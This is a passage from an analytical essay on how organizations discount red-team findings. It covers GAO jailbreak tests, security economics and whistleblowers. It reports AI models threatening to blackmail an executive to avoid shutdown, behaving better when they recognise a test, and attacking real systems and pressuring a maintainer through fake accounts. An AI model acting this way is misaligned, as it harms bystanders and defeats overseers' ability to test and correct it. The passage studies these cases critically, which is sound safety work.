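| One test of any of the four platforms | 4 of 4 | 100% |

As with prompt injection, an attacker can keep trying, so the risk depends on the chance of at least one failure across all tries. If tries are independent and 3 in 325 fail, that chance is about 9% for 10 tries, 60% for 100 and 95% for 325. A model that behaves acceptably more than 99% of the time would then almost certainly fail at least once if an attacker spent an afternoon or two trying.

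To limit the chance of any failure in 325 tries to 5%, OpenAI would need a failure rate of about one in 6,300, nearly 60 times lower than the rate it measured. It could also limit the number of tries. If it suspended an account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance of a failure before suspension would be about 17%, though an attacker could open another account.

These figures are rough because they rest on only three failures. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.7%, which corresponds to a 17% to 93% chance of at least one failure in 100 tries. The tries were also not independent. GAO's investigators learned from each refusal, which would make later failures more likely, but a platform that has become suspicious of a user might make them less likely.

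Another difference is that OpenAI compared single answers with its policy, while GAO asked whether the information as a whole would help someone carry out an attack. An attacker might combine several harmless-looking answers, or get no use from one that violates the policy. OpenAI's count therefore can't be converted into a probability that an attacker gets a workable plan.

GAO's 100% success rate is also uncertain because it comes from so few tests. One success in one attempt on ChatGPT is compatible, at the 95% level, with a success rate as low as 5%. If all four platforms were equally vulnerable, four successes in four attempts would put the lower bound at about 47%. Even a 47% success rate would be a poor result for safeguards against mass-casualty attacks.

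A count of responses can show whether a new version refuses more often than the last one on the same prompts, and it gives an early warning long before enough complete attacks have taken place to measure. But it is a poor answer to GAO, because a model can refuse most of the time and still give an attacker enough help to complete an attack.

### Whether the results are out of date

All four companies said they had improved their products since the spring. GAO finished its report in October and released it about a month later, so it isn't a measurement of the models people used in November. This objection is fairer than a complaint about the testers' skill, because software changes and a company may have fixed the weakness GAO found.

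But developers can object to almost any careful outside test on the grounds that it covered a superseded model. GAO needed months to run its tests, consult experts and collect comments, and developers release new models faster than that. If this objection were enough to dismiss a result, only the developers' own tests would count.

There is also some reason to doubt that the new versions are safe. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) concluded in December 2025 that no current generative AI system was immune to malicious use. The companies were already updating their safeguards then, and all four platforms still failed the following spring. An attacker also needs only one platform to fail. Even if each company independently had an 80% chance of having fixed the problem, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of the four platforms remained vulnerable.

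The companies could settle the matter by retesting with testers who are free to improvise, as GAO's were. Reusing GAO's old prompts would be too easy a test, because a developer can train a model to refuse those and leave it vulnerable to slightly different ones.

Anthropic has built an automated red team that could make such retests cheaper. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing the automated red team with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic chose the standard in advance, which makes the result more credible, but it also judged the result itself. The system covers a different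 danger from GAO's scenarios, but the same approach could test every new model on the day it is ready.

When it set that goal, Anthropic questioned how realistic its own earlier tests were, writing that it might need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its methods could simulate. Like the Pentagon test office's complaints about the Pentagon's red teams, this is a reason to give a passed test less weight.

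### Anthropic's blackmail tests

GAO tested what a person could get a model to do. Other tests examine what a model does on its own when it has a goal and an opportunity to do harm. In these cases developers have no hostile user to blame, and the dispute is about whether the situation could ever arise.

The best-known example is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues gave 16 models from several developers control of email at a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the Grok model did so in 80%.

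Critics called the scenario contrived, and the researchers conceded much of the criticism. They had placed the important facts close together, which could have made blackmail unusually conspicuous, and had left the model few other ways to protect its goal. They compared this to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a gun shown early in a play should go off by the end. They also knew of no model that had behaved this way in real use.

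The criticism is correct about the 96%. The rate of blackmail in real use is the chance that such a situation arises multiplied by the chance that the model then chooses blackmail. The researchers measured only the second chance, in a situation they had built to provoke blackmail. Such situations may be very rare in real use. But if one arose in every ten million tasks, and people gave such agents 100 million tasks a day, a 96% rate would still produce about ten cases of blackmail daily.

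The criticism does not support the stronger conclusion that the models were harmlessly acting out a story. The researchers found that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it had been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have chosen blackmail more often when it said it was in a test. The researchers did not control which belief the model expressed, though, so something else about those runs might explain part of the gap.

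Summerfield, Luettgau, Dubois and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, made a broader critique in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on "scheming", in which AI models secretly pursue goals that their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers had been too quick to see human abilities in their animals. Herbert Terrace, who had raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky to use sign language, concluded from videotapes that the teachers had prompted much of Nim's signing.

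Summerfield and colleagues identified three faults that AI researchers risked repeating: reading human traits into other agents, relying too much on anecdotes and description, and working without a strong theory. They wanted researchers to state hypotheses and compare results with proper control conditions. A transcript of a model threatening someone is memorable, but without a control it can't show which feature of the situation produced the threat.

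The blackmail tests hold up fairly well against the charge of relying on anecdotes, because Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario many times on each model and varied its elements. Some models still resorted to blackmail when the researchers kept the threat of replacement but removed the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Blackmail would harm the executive who received the email whether or not the model had anything like a desire to survive.

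The lack of a theory is a more serious problem, because researchers who do not know why a model turned to blackmail cannot say which ordinary situations would have the same effect. An engineer who knows that cold stiffens rubber can predict which launches are dangerous, but nobody can predict when a model will behave badly from a list of email scenarios in which it did.

### Evaluation awareness

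Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rank the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with about 92% for people. The study measured whether models could tell the difference when asked, so it does not prove that they behave differently when tested.

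If models recognize tests, a good result can be as doubtful as a bad one. For example, a safe model might pass a test 99% of the time, while an unsafe one always passes when it recognizes the test but passes only 10% of the time when it doesn't. A developer initially thinks its model is equally likely to be either.

| Chance that the unsafe model recognizes the test | Chance that it passes | Developer's belief that the model is safe after a pass |
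|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 55% | 64% |
| 80% | 82% | 55% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a pass is almost no evidence of safety if the unsafe model usually recognizes the test and behaves well. A failure is still strong evidence that a model is unsafe, because the safe model in this example rarely fails. It would be weaker evidence if safe models sometimes recognized a test and misbehaved because they thought the testers wanted them to. Developers therefore need to know both how often a model recognizes a test and how it behaves when it does.

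Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe." Anthropic argues in the report that severe, pervasive misalignment it has not detected is very unlikely. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. One of the supporting claims depends on Anthropic's assessment of the models' behavior and would be weaker if the models had often recognized the tests. The other claims draw on experience with earlier models and on how Anthropic trained these ones, and they depend less directly on whether the models recognized the tests.

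Asking a model whether it suspects a test is a weak check, since it may recognize the test without mentioning it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which Anthropic researchers identified and suppressed patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognizing a test. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that awareness had been improving its results. The method is imperfect, because suppressing those patterns may also disturb the model's other behavior.

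### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

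In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not reduce the attack rate. The institute replayed the scenario, including this information in some replays, to examine the defense that the model thought the project was part of the exercise. If the model had attacked only for that reason, the information should have made attacks less common.

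The model also seems to have had the relevant knowledge. When the institute asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A test that only asked questions would have made this model look better than a test that let it act.

The replay does not completely rule out the defense, because the model may not have believed the statement that the target was real. Someone might write the same statement to make an exercise more convincing. But the defense now depends on the extra assumption that the model disbelieved it, and an operator could not rely on a plain warning to protect bystanders.

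Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have become better at recognizing the scenario. The lower attack rate fits both explanations, which predict different behavior in real use. Comparing only the runs in which the models showed no sign of suspicion would help, though the models might still have been suspicious in some of those runs without writing it down.

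Whether a model believes it is in a test makes little difference to the people whose systems it attacks. A model that mistakes a real company for part of a test is dangerous because of that mistake. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems.

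### What a fair objection has to show

Calling the scenario artificial is only the first step in a fair objection to an AI test. The critic also has to identify a specific difference between the test and real use, give evidence that the difference affected the result, and state which conclusion should change and by how much.

The objection to the blackmail tests meets this standard as a challenge to the 96% rate, because the researchers explained how they had made blackmail more likely, but not as an argument that the models would never blackmail anyone in practice. Google said that GAO tested earlier models. That difference is real, but without results from the new models, it doesn't show that the weakness is gone.

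A developer that dismisses a failed test because the model must have known it was being tested should also give less weight to the tests the model passed, unless it can show that the model recognized only the failed one. The same reasoning applies to objections to the FAA's checkpoint tests.

Developers who call a test unrealistic should also provide more evidence than outside critics, because they have the models, the records of real use and, in many cases, the test conversations. An academic may have no way to check whether a scenario is realistic. Since a developer usually can, its objection deserves less weight if it has not run a more realistic test.

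A retest would have to be fairly large to be reassuring. Suppose a company gave ten new testers 24 working hours each to repeat GAO's scenario on its current model, and all of them failed. That would be much better than GAO's result, but still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% at the 95% level. Bringing the upper bound below 5% would take 59 testers, all of them failing.

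## Fixes that cost money now and show no visible benefit

A manager can accept that a test was realistic and the weakness is serious, and still leave it alone because the repair would immediately add to the budget or delay a release. If the repair works, the benefit is an attack that fails or never happens, so nobody sees it. The airlines that paid for checkpoint screening in the 1990s knew what every contract cost, but they could not count the hijackings that better screeners might have prevented.

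### One manager's calculation

Suppose a red team finds a weakness that would cost $2 million to fix. Each year there is a 1% chance that someone exploits it, causing a breach that costs the organization $100 million. The chance of a breach within ten years is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, so completely removing the weakness would avoid about $9.6 million in expected loss. In expectation, the fix pays for itself in just over two years. Discounting future losses at 5% a year would lower the ten-year benefit to about $7.4 million, still well above the cost.

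The manager who has to approve the fix expects to stay for three years. The manager's budget would cover the full $2 million but only about a fifth of the damage from a breach, with shareholders, insurers and other departments bearing the rest. Over those three years, the fix would save that budget an expected 0.2 × $100 million × (1 − 0.99^3), or about $0.6 million, so the manager declines.

| Years counted | Share of the loss counted | Expected loss avoided | Worth $2 million? |
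|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | $9.6 million | Yes |
| 3 | All | $3.0 million | Yes |
| 10 | One fifth | $1.9 million | Just short |
| 3 | One fifth | $0.6 million | No |

The main problem is that the manager pays for the whole repair but bears only a fifth of the loss. The manager's short stay would not stop the repair by itself, because a manager who bore the whole loss for three years would approve it. If a central fund paid four fifths of the cost, the manager would have reason to approve the repair, spending $0.4 million to avoid losing $0.6 million.

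Managers are unlikely to learn from experience that declining the fix was a mistake. One who declines it and leaves after three years has a 97% chance of having seen no breach. A manager who approved the same fix elsewhere would also have seen no breach, but would have had $2 million less to spend on other things. An insurer or regulator who sees many organizations is better placed to notice the difference, because about three of every 100 that left such a weakness open for three years would suffer a breach.

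In practice, the 1% annual chance of an attack is the hardest number to estimate. A red team can show that an attack works, but usually not how often anyone will try it. If the true chance were 0.1% a year, the ten-year benefit would be only about $1 million, and even the organization as a whole would be right to decline the fix. A manager who would rather not spend the money can choose the lower estimate, and several years without an attack will do little to prove it wrong.

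### When a finding is not worth fixing

Some findings do cost more to fix than they are worth. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In their model, v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks. The expected loss is therefore vL. Spending z dollars lowers the chance of success to S(z, v), and the net benefit is

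[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar would reduce the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb calculated this amount for two families of formulas for S, v/(αz + 1)^β and v^(αz + 1), where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. In both families, the best amount is never more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss, and it is usually well below that.

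In one of their examples, an attack is certain to succeed and would cause a loss (L) of $400,000. In the simplest version of the first formula (α = 0.00001 and β = 1), spending $100,000 halves the expected loss to $200,000. Halving it again would take another $200,000 and save only $100,000. The firm should therefore stop at $100,000 and knowingly accept half the original expected loss.

Under the second formula, very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm should spend nothing on it. With the same values of α and L, extra spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that monitoring them all, even for mild protection, would cost too much.

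These results are a good reason not to demand that an organization fix everything its red team finds. But the 37% limit depends on Gordon and Loeb's assumptions that a firm can buy security in small amounts, with no fixed costs and with diminishing returns. The fix in the manager's example costs about 21% of the ten-year expected loss, but even a $9 million fix would be worth buying if it removed the whole $9.6 million expected loss and no cheaper partial fix existed.

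Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses, because they assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes, which is unrealistic if one bad outcome could ruin it. Their limit therefore does not cover an AI system that could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. They counted only the firm's own losses, so harm to customers or bystanders counts only if the firm has to pay for it. They also did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and the firm's head of information security, and those conflicts distort the manager's calculation.

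The firm in the model can spend money to make a breach less likely but not less harmful, so the 37% limit does not apply to measures that contain the damage, such as restricting what an AI agent can do.

A manager who leaves a finding unfixed because of cost should be able to state the loss and the chance of attack they assumed. They should also reach the same decision when they count the full loss over the life of the system. If the decision depends on how much of the loss they would bear themselves or when they expect to leave, the organization is discounting the finding.

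### Voters who reward relief but not preparedness

Elected officials face a similar problem with natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with changes in the presidential vote in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004, after allowing for national swings. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money, which arrives after a disaster, but on average they did not respond to money spent on preparedness, such as flood control.

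Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of future damage. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness. Disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year over the same period.

A president's short term in office only partly explains the neglect. More than $7 of the $15 benefit came within a single election cycle, so preparedness would have paid off soon enough for many of the politicians who funded it, if voters had noticed it. But voters cannot see how much worse a flood would have been without a levee.

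Another possible explanation is that voters may prefer money they receive themselves, even if they understand the value of a levee. Most relief consisted of direct payments, while preparedness mostly paid for things that a whole community shares. Healy and Malhotra discuss both possibilities but mainly studied how people voted, not why. The $15 figure is an average for the fairly small programs that existed, so the next billion dollars might prevent less damage per dollar.

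Later work supports the idea that poor information is part of the problem. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study in *Political Behavior* of people's experience of disasters and their knowledge of policy. The findings suggest that people oppose preparedness spending because they don't know about or misunderstand its advantages over relief, not because they have never lived through a disaster. If managers are similar, a red team would do better to tell them what each weakness could cost and how likely that loss is than to wait for an incident to change their minds.

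### A weakness that management had accepted

Managers at one American infrastructure operator knew about a weakness before a red team found it. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a November 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes the test, which the operator had requested and which lasted about three months. CISA did not name the operator.

The operator's security team had warned management that a web server was running outdated, insecure software, and management accepted the risk. The security team then set up a vulnerability disclosure program, which lets outsiders look for weaknesses and report them. A participant broke in through the same software. The break-in helped win management's support for a firewall that can block attacks on web applications, but the security team left it in monitoring mode, so it could record attacks but not stop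 them.

The outsider had apparently also left behind a web shell, a small program that lets anyone who finds it run commands on the server. CISA's red team first sent deceptive emails to 13 employees, which failed, then found the web shell and used it to get in. Within a week the team had lasting access to four Linux servers, and after about two weeks it had taken over a machine that controls logins to the Windows network. From there it could reach almost any Windows computer. The team got into several sensitive business systems but did not find a way to the devices that control physical equipment.

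CISA concluded that the operator's leaders had "miscalculated the potential impact and likelihood" of an attack through the known weakness. Their decision may have been defensible if the software was expensive to replace and a break-in seemed unlikely, but it was much harder to defend once an outsider had broken in.

That break-in gave management visible evidence of the risk, which the security team's warning had not. The firewall visibly showed that the operator had responded, whether or not it blocked anything. CISA found that the security team either had no process for checking that a fix worked or did not carry it out properly, and a retest would have caught the problem.

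The operator had made a similar trade-off on a shared file store, where it switched off a default protection to accommodate a few old systems. Staff would have noticed immediately if those systems had stopped working, but nobody saw the danger of the setting until the red team used it to read hundreds of users' files and collect 61 private login keys. By then, containing the red team would have required shutting down a critical server, which would have interrupted hundreds of systems.

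### The GPT-4o update

Favorable measurements, like costs, can outweigh a warning. In April 2025 OpenAI had favorable measurements of an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, while some of its testers had only a vague unease about it. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

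OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users tried the new version. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model at length before release, thought its behavior was slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, though staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call."

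The testers' unease was too vague to count as a finding. If OpenAI blocked every update that struck someone as odd, it would probably release very few. But the A/B test was poor evidence about whether the model was sycophantic, however many users took part. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model would likely do well in a test of whether users like it.

OpenAI had also added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. Users' preference for agreeable answers therefore influenced both the model's training and the decision to approve it.

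OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update based only on the testers' subjective impressions. It could also have waited a few days while someone worked out what was bothering the testers and wrote a test for it, which would have cost little. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, knew by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It could learn quickly that this was necessary because hundreds of millions of people were using the product. A company gets no such feedback about a weakness that attackers exploit once in a hundred years, so it has to take the testers' warning seriously without evidence from users.

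### The e-mails about OpenAI's release schedule

*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in Business Standard, describes e-mails that two OpenAI employees sent to top executives that year, months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no further security measures followed.

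OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every safety report and concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts at once when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. He accepted that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some AI development. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of the same report, gives his reply at length. In that account, he does not dispute what the executives wrote.

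The exchange is fairly well established because the Times saw the messages, but the claim that nothing changed afterwards relies on anonymous employees. They also said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that managers either ignored them or acted very slowly.

Whether the executives made a bad decision depends partly on how long better monitoring would have taken. If it would have delayed the release by many months, they faced a real trade-off. But OpenAI already had automated monitors for much of its other work, so extending them to these tests may have been fairly cheap. The Hugging Face breach also suggests that the employees were asking for something useful.

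OpenAI lost time anyway. 杨 reports that in late September the company paused training of its most powerful models after finding that they had bypassed new restrictions on internet access. It then held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. The earlier e-mails were also internal warnings, but by September executives had seen the harm that ignoring one could do.

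### Two developers that accepted a cost

Developers sometimes give up performance for a benefit they will never be able to demonstrate. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, to make the model less useful to criminals. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

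The choice of training data was especially important because Moonshot later published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can now run a copy without Moonshot's supervision and without an account that Moonshot could suspend. Gaps in the model's knowledge remain in every copy unless someone retrains that copy.

A model that scores 81% is still capable of hacking well. If attempts at each task were independent, two attempts would succeed about 96% of the time (1 − 0.19²), more often than one attempt by the higher-scoring version. The real protection is probably better, because a model that lacks the knowledge for a task may fail however often it tries. The commercial cost seems to have been modest. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one independent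 index in early December.

Anthropic accepted a larger cost when it delayed pretraining its next model, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on November 30, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that no incident had prompted it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research more capable ones.

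Anthropic's six-week training delay may have very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, modeled the delay in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and its delay does not bind any other developer.

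But the forecast covers only timing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model harder to steal or less likely to deceive people, the delay could be worth much more than two or three days. Most of that benefit would also be invisible, because it would consist of thefts and deceptions that did not happen.

Moonshot and Anthropic both announced their decisions, which may have made the cost easier to justify because customers, regulators and potential employees would otherwise have no way to observe a prevented attack. Publicized restraint can benefit a developer by improving its reputation. It also gives developers a reason to prefer precautions that sound impressive, even if others would work better.

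### How competition spreads the benefit

A developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the full cost of the lost time and sales. Much of the benefit goes to other people, including its competitors, who would also suffer from a serious accident or the public reaction to one. Suppose each of five developers could take a precaution that costs it $100 million and reduces the expected losses of all five by $60 million each. The precaution is worth $300 million to the group, but a developer that acts alone spends $100 million to reduce its own expected losses by $60 million.

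If all five take the precaution, each spends $100 million and gains $300 million, so they would all benefit from an agreement to take it. But each could save a further $40 million by breaking the agreement while the others kept it, so they would need a way to check and enforce it. A developer acting alone pays the full cost for a fifth of the benefit, which puts it in much the same position as the manager. Counting harm to the public would make the precaution more valuable, but it wouldn't give any developer more reason to pay for it.

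One company acting alone can do little to prevent misuse, because an attacker needs only one model that will help. Suppose each of four AI platforms has an independent 50% chance of helping a particular attacker. The attacker then has about a 94% chance of getting help from at least one. If one company makes its platform completely safe, that chance falls only to about 88%. If three companies have already done so, the fourth can lower it from 50% to zero. The first company to act therefore gets the least protection for its money, although its fix makes the others' fixes more valuable.

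This argument applies less to weaknesses that mainly hurt the company itself. A developer that leaves its customers' conversations exposed could lose those customers, so it has a reason to fix the weakness whatever its competitors do. It may still put off the work because its engineers are busy with the next release, but then it is neglecting its own interests as well as other people's.

Competition over chatbots, which the launch of ChatGPT set off in late 2022, also cannot explain everything at OpenAI. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices before the launch, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

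## Discrediting the people who report the findings

A manager who can neither fault a test nor justify ignoring it on grounds of cost can still question the person who reported the result. Doing so doesn't address the result, because the X-ray still missed the fake bomb even if the tester is bitter, careless or disloyal.

### From the finding to its author

Attention can shift from the finding to the tester in stages. First, someone asks whether the tester raised the matter out of a grudge or ambition. Then people ask whether the tester told the right people, in the right order, using documents the tester was allowed to share. If the answer is no, the organization can suspend the tester's clearance, badge or computer account. The tester then cannot gather more evidence or look up the records needed to defend the finding. Some colleagues who see this keep their own findings to themselves.

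Every stage can be legitimate. Some people do report out of spite, some do leak secrets, and employers routinely cut off access during an investigation. An organization is discounting the findings when it investigates the person who reported a weakness instead of the weakness itself.

The last stage can do the most damage because it affects findings unrelated to the original dispute. Suppose ten people know about a serious weakness and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If a colleague's dismissal cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 40%. If only two people know, the same cut lowers it from 51% to about 10%.

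Managers also learn less from silence. Suppose they start out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a weakness exists, and nobody reports weaknesses that don't exist. Hearing nothing from ten willing colleagues lowers that probability to about 3%, while hearing nothing from ten frightened ones lowers it only to 37%.

### Experiments on bearers of bad news

In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), John, Blunden and Liu ran eleven experiments to test whether people dislike someone merely for delivering bad news. The messenger had no part in causing the outcome. In the first experiment, as the British Psychological Society describes it, participants could win an extra $2 depending on whether a number from a hat was odd or even. One research assistant drew the number and handed it to a colleague, who read it out. Participants who lost found that colleague relatively unlikeable.

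In later experiments, participants disliked the messenger but not bystanders, and this dislike was distinct from the reaction to hearing something one disagrees with. John and colleagues think it comes partly from a desire to make sense of chance events. Bad news strengthened that desire, and when the researchers strengthened it directly, participants disliked the messenger more. The dislike was also stronger when the bad news was unexpected.

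Participants who disliked the messenger also tended to believe the messenger had bad motives. When the researchers made it clear that the messenger meant well, the dislike weakened. Bad news alone can make a manager suspect that a tester has an agenda, so the suspicion is poor evidence that the tester has one. The result for unexpected news suggests that managers who were most confident before a test will be the most suspicious of the tester afterwards.

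The experiments involved strangers and small stakes, and disliking someone is very different from disbelieving or dismissing them. Red team members also differ from the innocent messengers in the experiments because they chose the attack and tried to make it succeed. That probably makes resentment more likely, though participants in the experiments didn't have to keep working with the messenger.

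### Westrum's three kinds of organization

The American sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organizations by how they handle information, including how they treat the people who bring it. His fullest account of the scheme is a 2004 article in a medical journal on quality and safety.

| Type | Main concern | Treatment of messengers | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Personal power | Punishes them | Looks for a scapegoat |
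| Bureaucratic | Rules and departments | Neglects them | Assigns blame according to the rules |
| Generative | The mission | Trains them to report | Looks for the cause |

*The case for change*, a paper on the wellbeing of aviation workers, distinguishes types of organization by whether they hide, restrain or value information. The FAA of the 1990s mostly fits the bureaucratic type, because it recorded its red team's findings but did not track repairs.

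The best-known quantitative support comes from software companies. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim turned Westrum's descriptions into survey questions and collected more than 23,000 responses. They reported in *Accelerate* (2018) that teams with more generative answers also delivered software faster and more reliably. But the same people rated both their culture and their performance, and success may make a team more relaxed about bad news. The surveys also did not measure whether anyone acted on a security finding.

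Westrum's scheme works better as a description than as an explanation. If an organization is called pathological because it punishes messengers, that label cannot explain why it punished one. An organization can also be mixed, welcoming bad news from a hired consultant but punishing an employee who sends the same news to a newspaper.

### Richard Levernier and the nuclear weapons sites

Richard Levernier tested security at American nuclear weapons sites for their owner, the Department of Energy. Vanity Fair's *Nuclear Insecurity* (2003) describes the annual tests, in which American military commandos playing terrorists attacked Los Alamos, nine other major facilities and the trucks that carry nuclear weapons between sites. The attackers had to get in, seize plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and escape. The site's own guards tried to stop them, and both sides fired harmless lasers.

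Levernier, who ran the tests for six years, said that some facilities failed "year after year." According to *Nuke Labs Flop Security Tests* (2003), he said the attackers captured the plutonium and escaped in more than half of the tests at Los Alamos, sometimes without meeting a guard.

These figures come from Levernier's own account, and he didn't say how many attacks the Los Alamos figure covers. If there was one attack a year and the attackers won four of six, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 22% to 96%, and even the low end would be alarming for a site that stores plutonium.

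Levernier also formally alleged that the department's most sensitive sites did not use the explosives detectors that the department's own orders required, that Los Alamos had particular security risks, and that the department's security process and mock attacks were deficient. His complaint about the mock attacks is a reason for caution with his success rates, since a badly run exercise can favor either side.

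The department took away his security clearance, reportedly because he had given the press an unclassified document without permission. Officials maintained that the sites were well protected, but the same sites kept failing, and neither of two arguments in the department's favor explains why. The department had a legitimate interest in controlling what testers made public, because a list of sites that lose to mock attackers is useful to real ones, and even unclassified information can do harm. It could also have objected that the tests were unrealistic, since few terrorist groups could field a squad as good as American commandos.

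Losing the clearance ended Levernier's work as a tester, and he had little legal recourse. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a clearance decision. An agency could therefore get rid of a tester by removing the clearance the job required, and so avoid most of the protections against unfair dismissal. President Obama barred agencies from using clearance decisions for retaliation in 2012, but this came too late to help Levernier.

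The security chief at Los Alamos during the failed tests fared better. The laboratory had removed him from the post but let him return as a consultant by October 2003, *Nuke Labs Flop Security Tests* reported. The laboratory and the department made their decisions separately, so the contrast doesn't prove a common policy. Other testers could still have concluded that publicizing a failed test was worse for a career than failing one.

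An organization can also declare something secret after approving its release. James Doyle, an analyst at Los Alamos, wrote an article in favor of eliminating nuclear weapons, and the laboratory's security experts cleared it for publication. The Center for Public Integrity (2014) reported that after a congressional staff member complained, senior officials classified the article retroactively, docked Doyle's pay and canceled his clearances. The deputy secretary of energy rejected his whistleblower complaint. Later, the head of the department's nuclear weapons agency asked the inspector general to examine whether Doyle had been dismissed because of his article or his views. Doyle was expressing an opinion, not reporting a test, but his case shows why it matters when an organization decided that something was secret, since he had followed the procedure that existed when he wrote.

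### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR.

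Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in separate posts on social media.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
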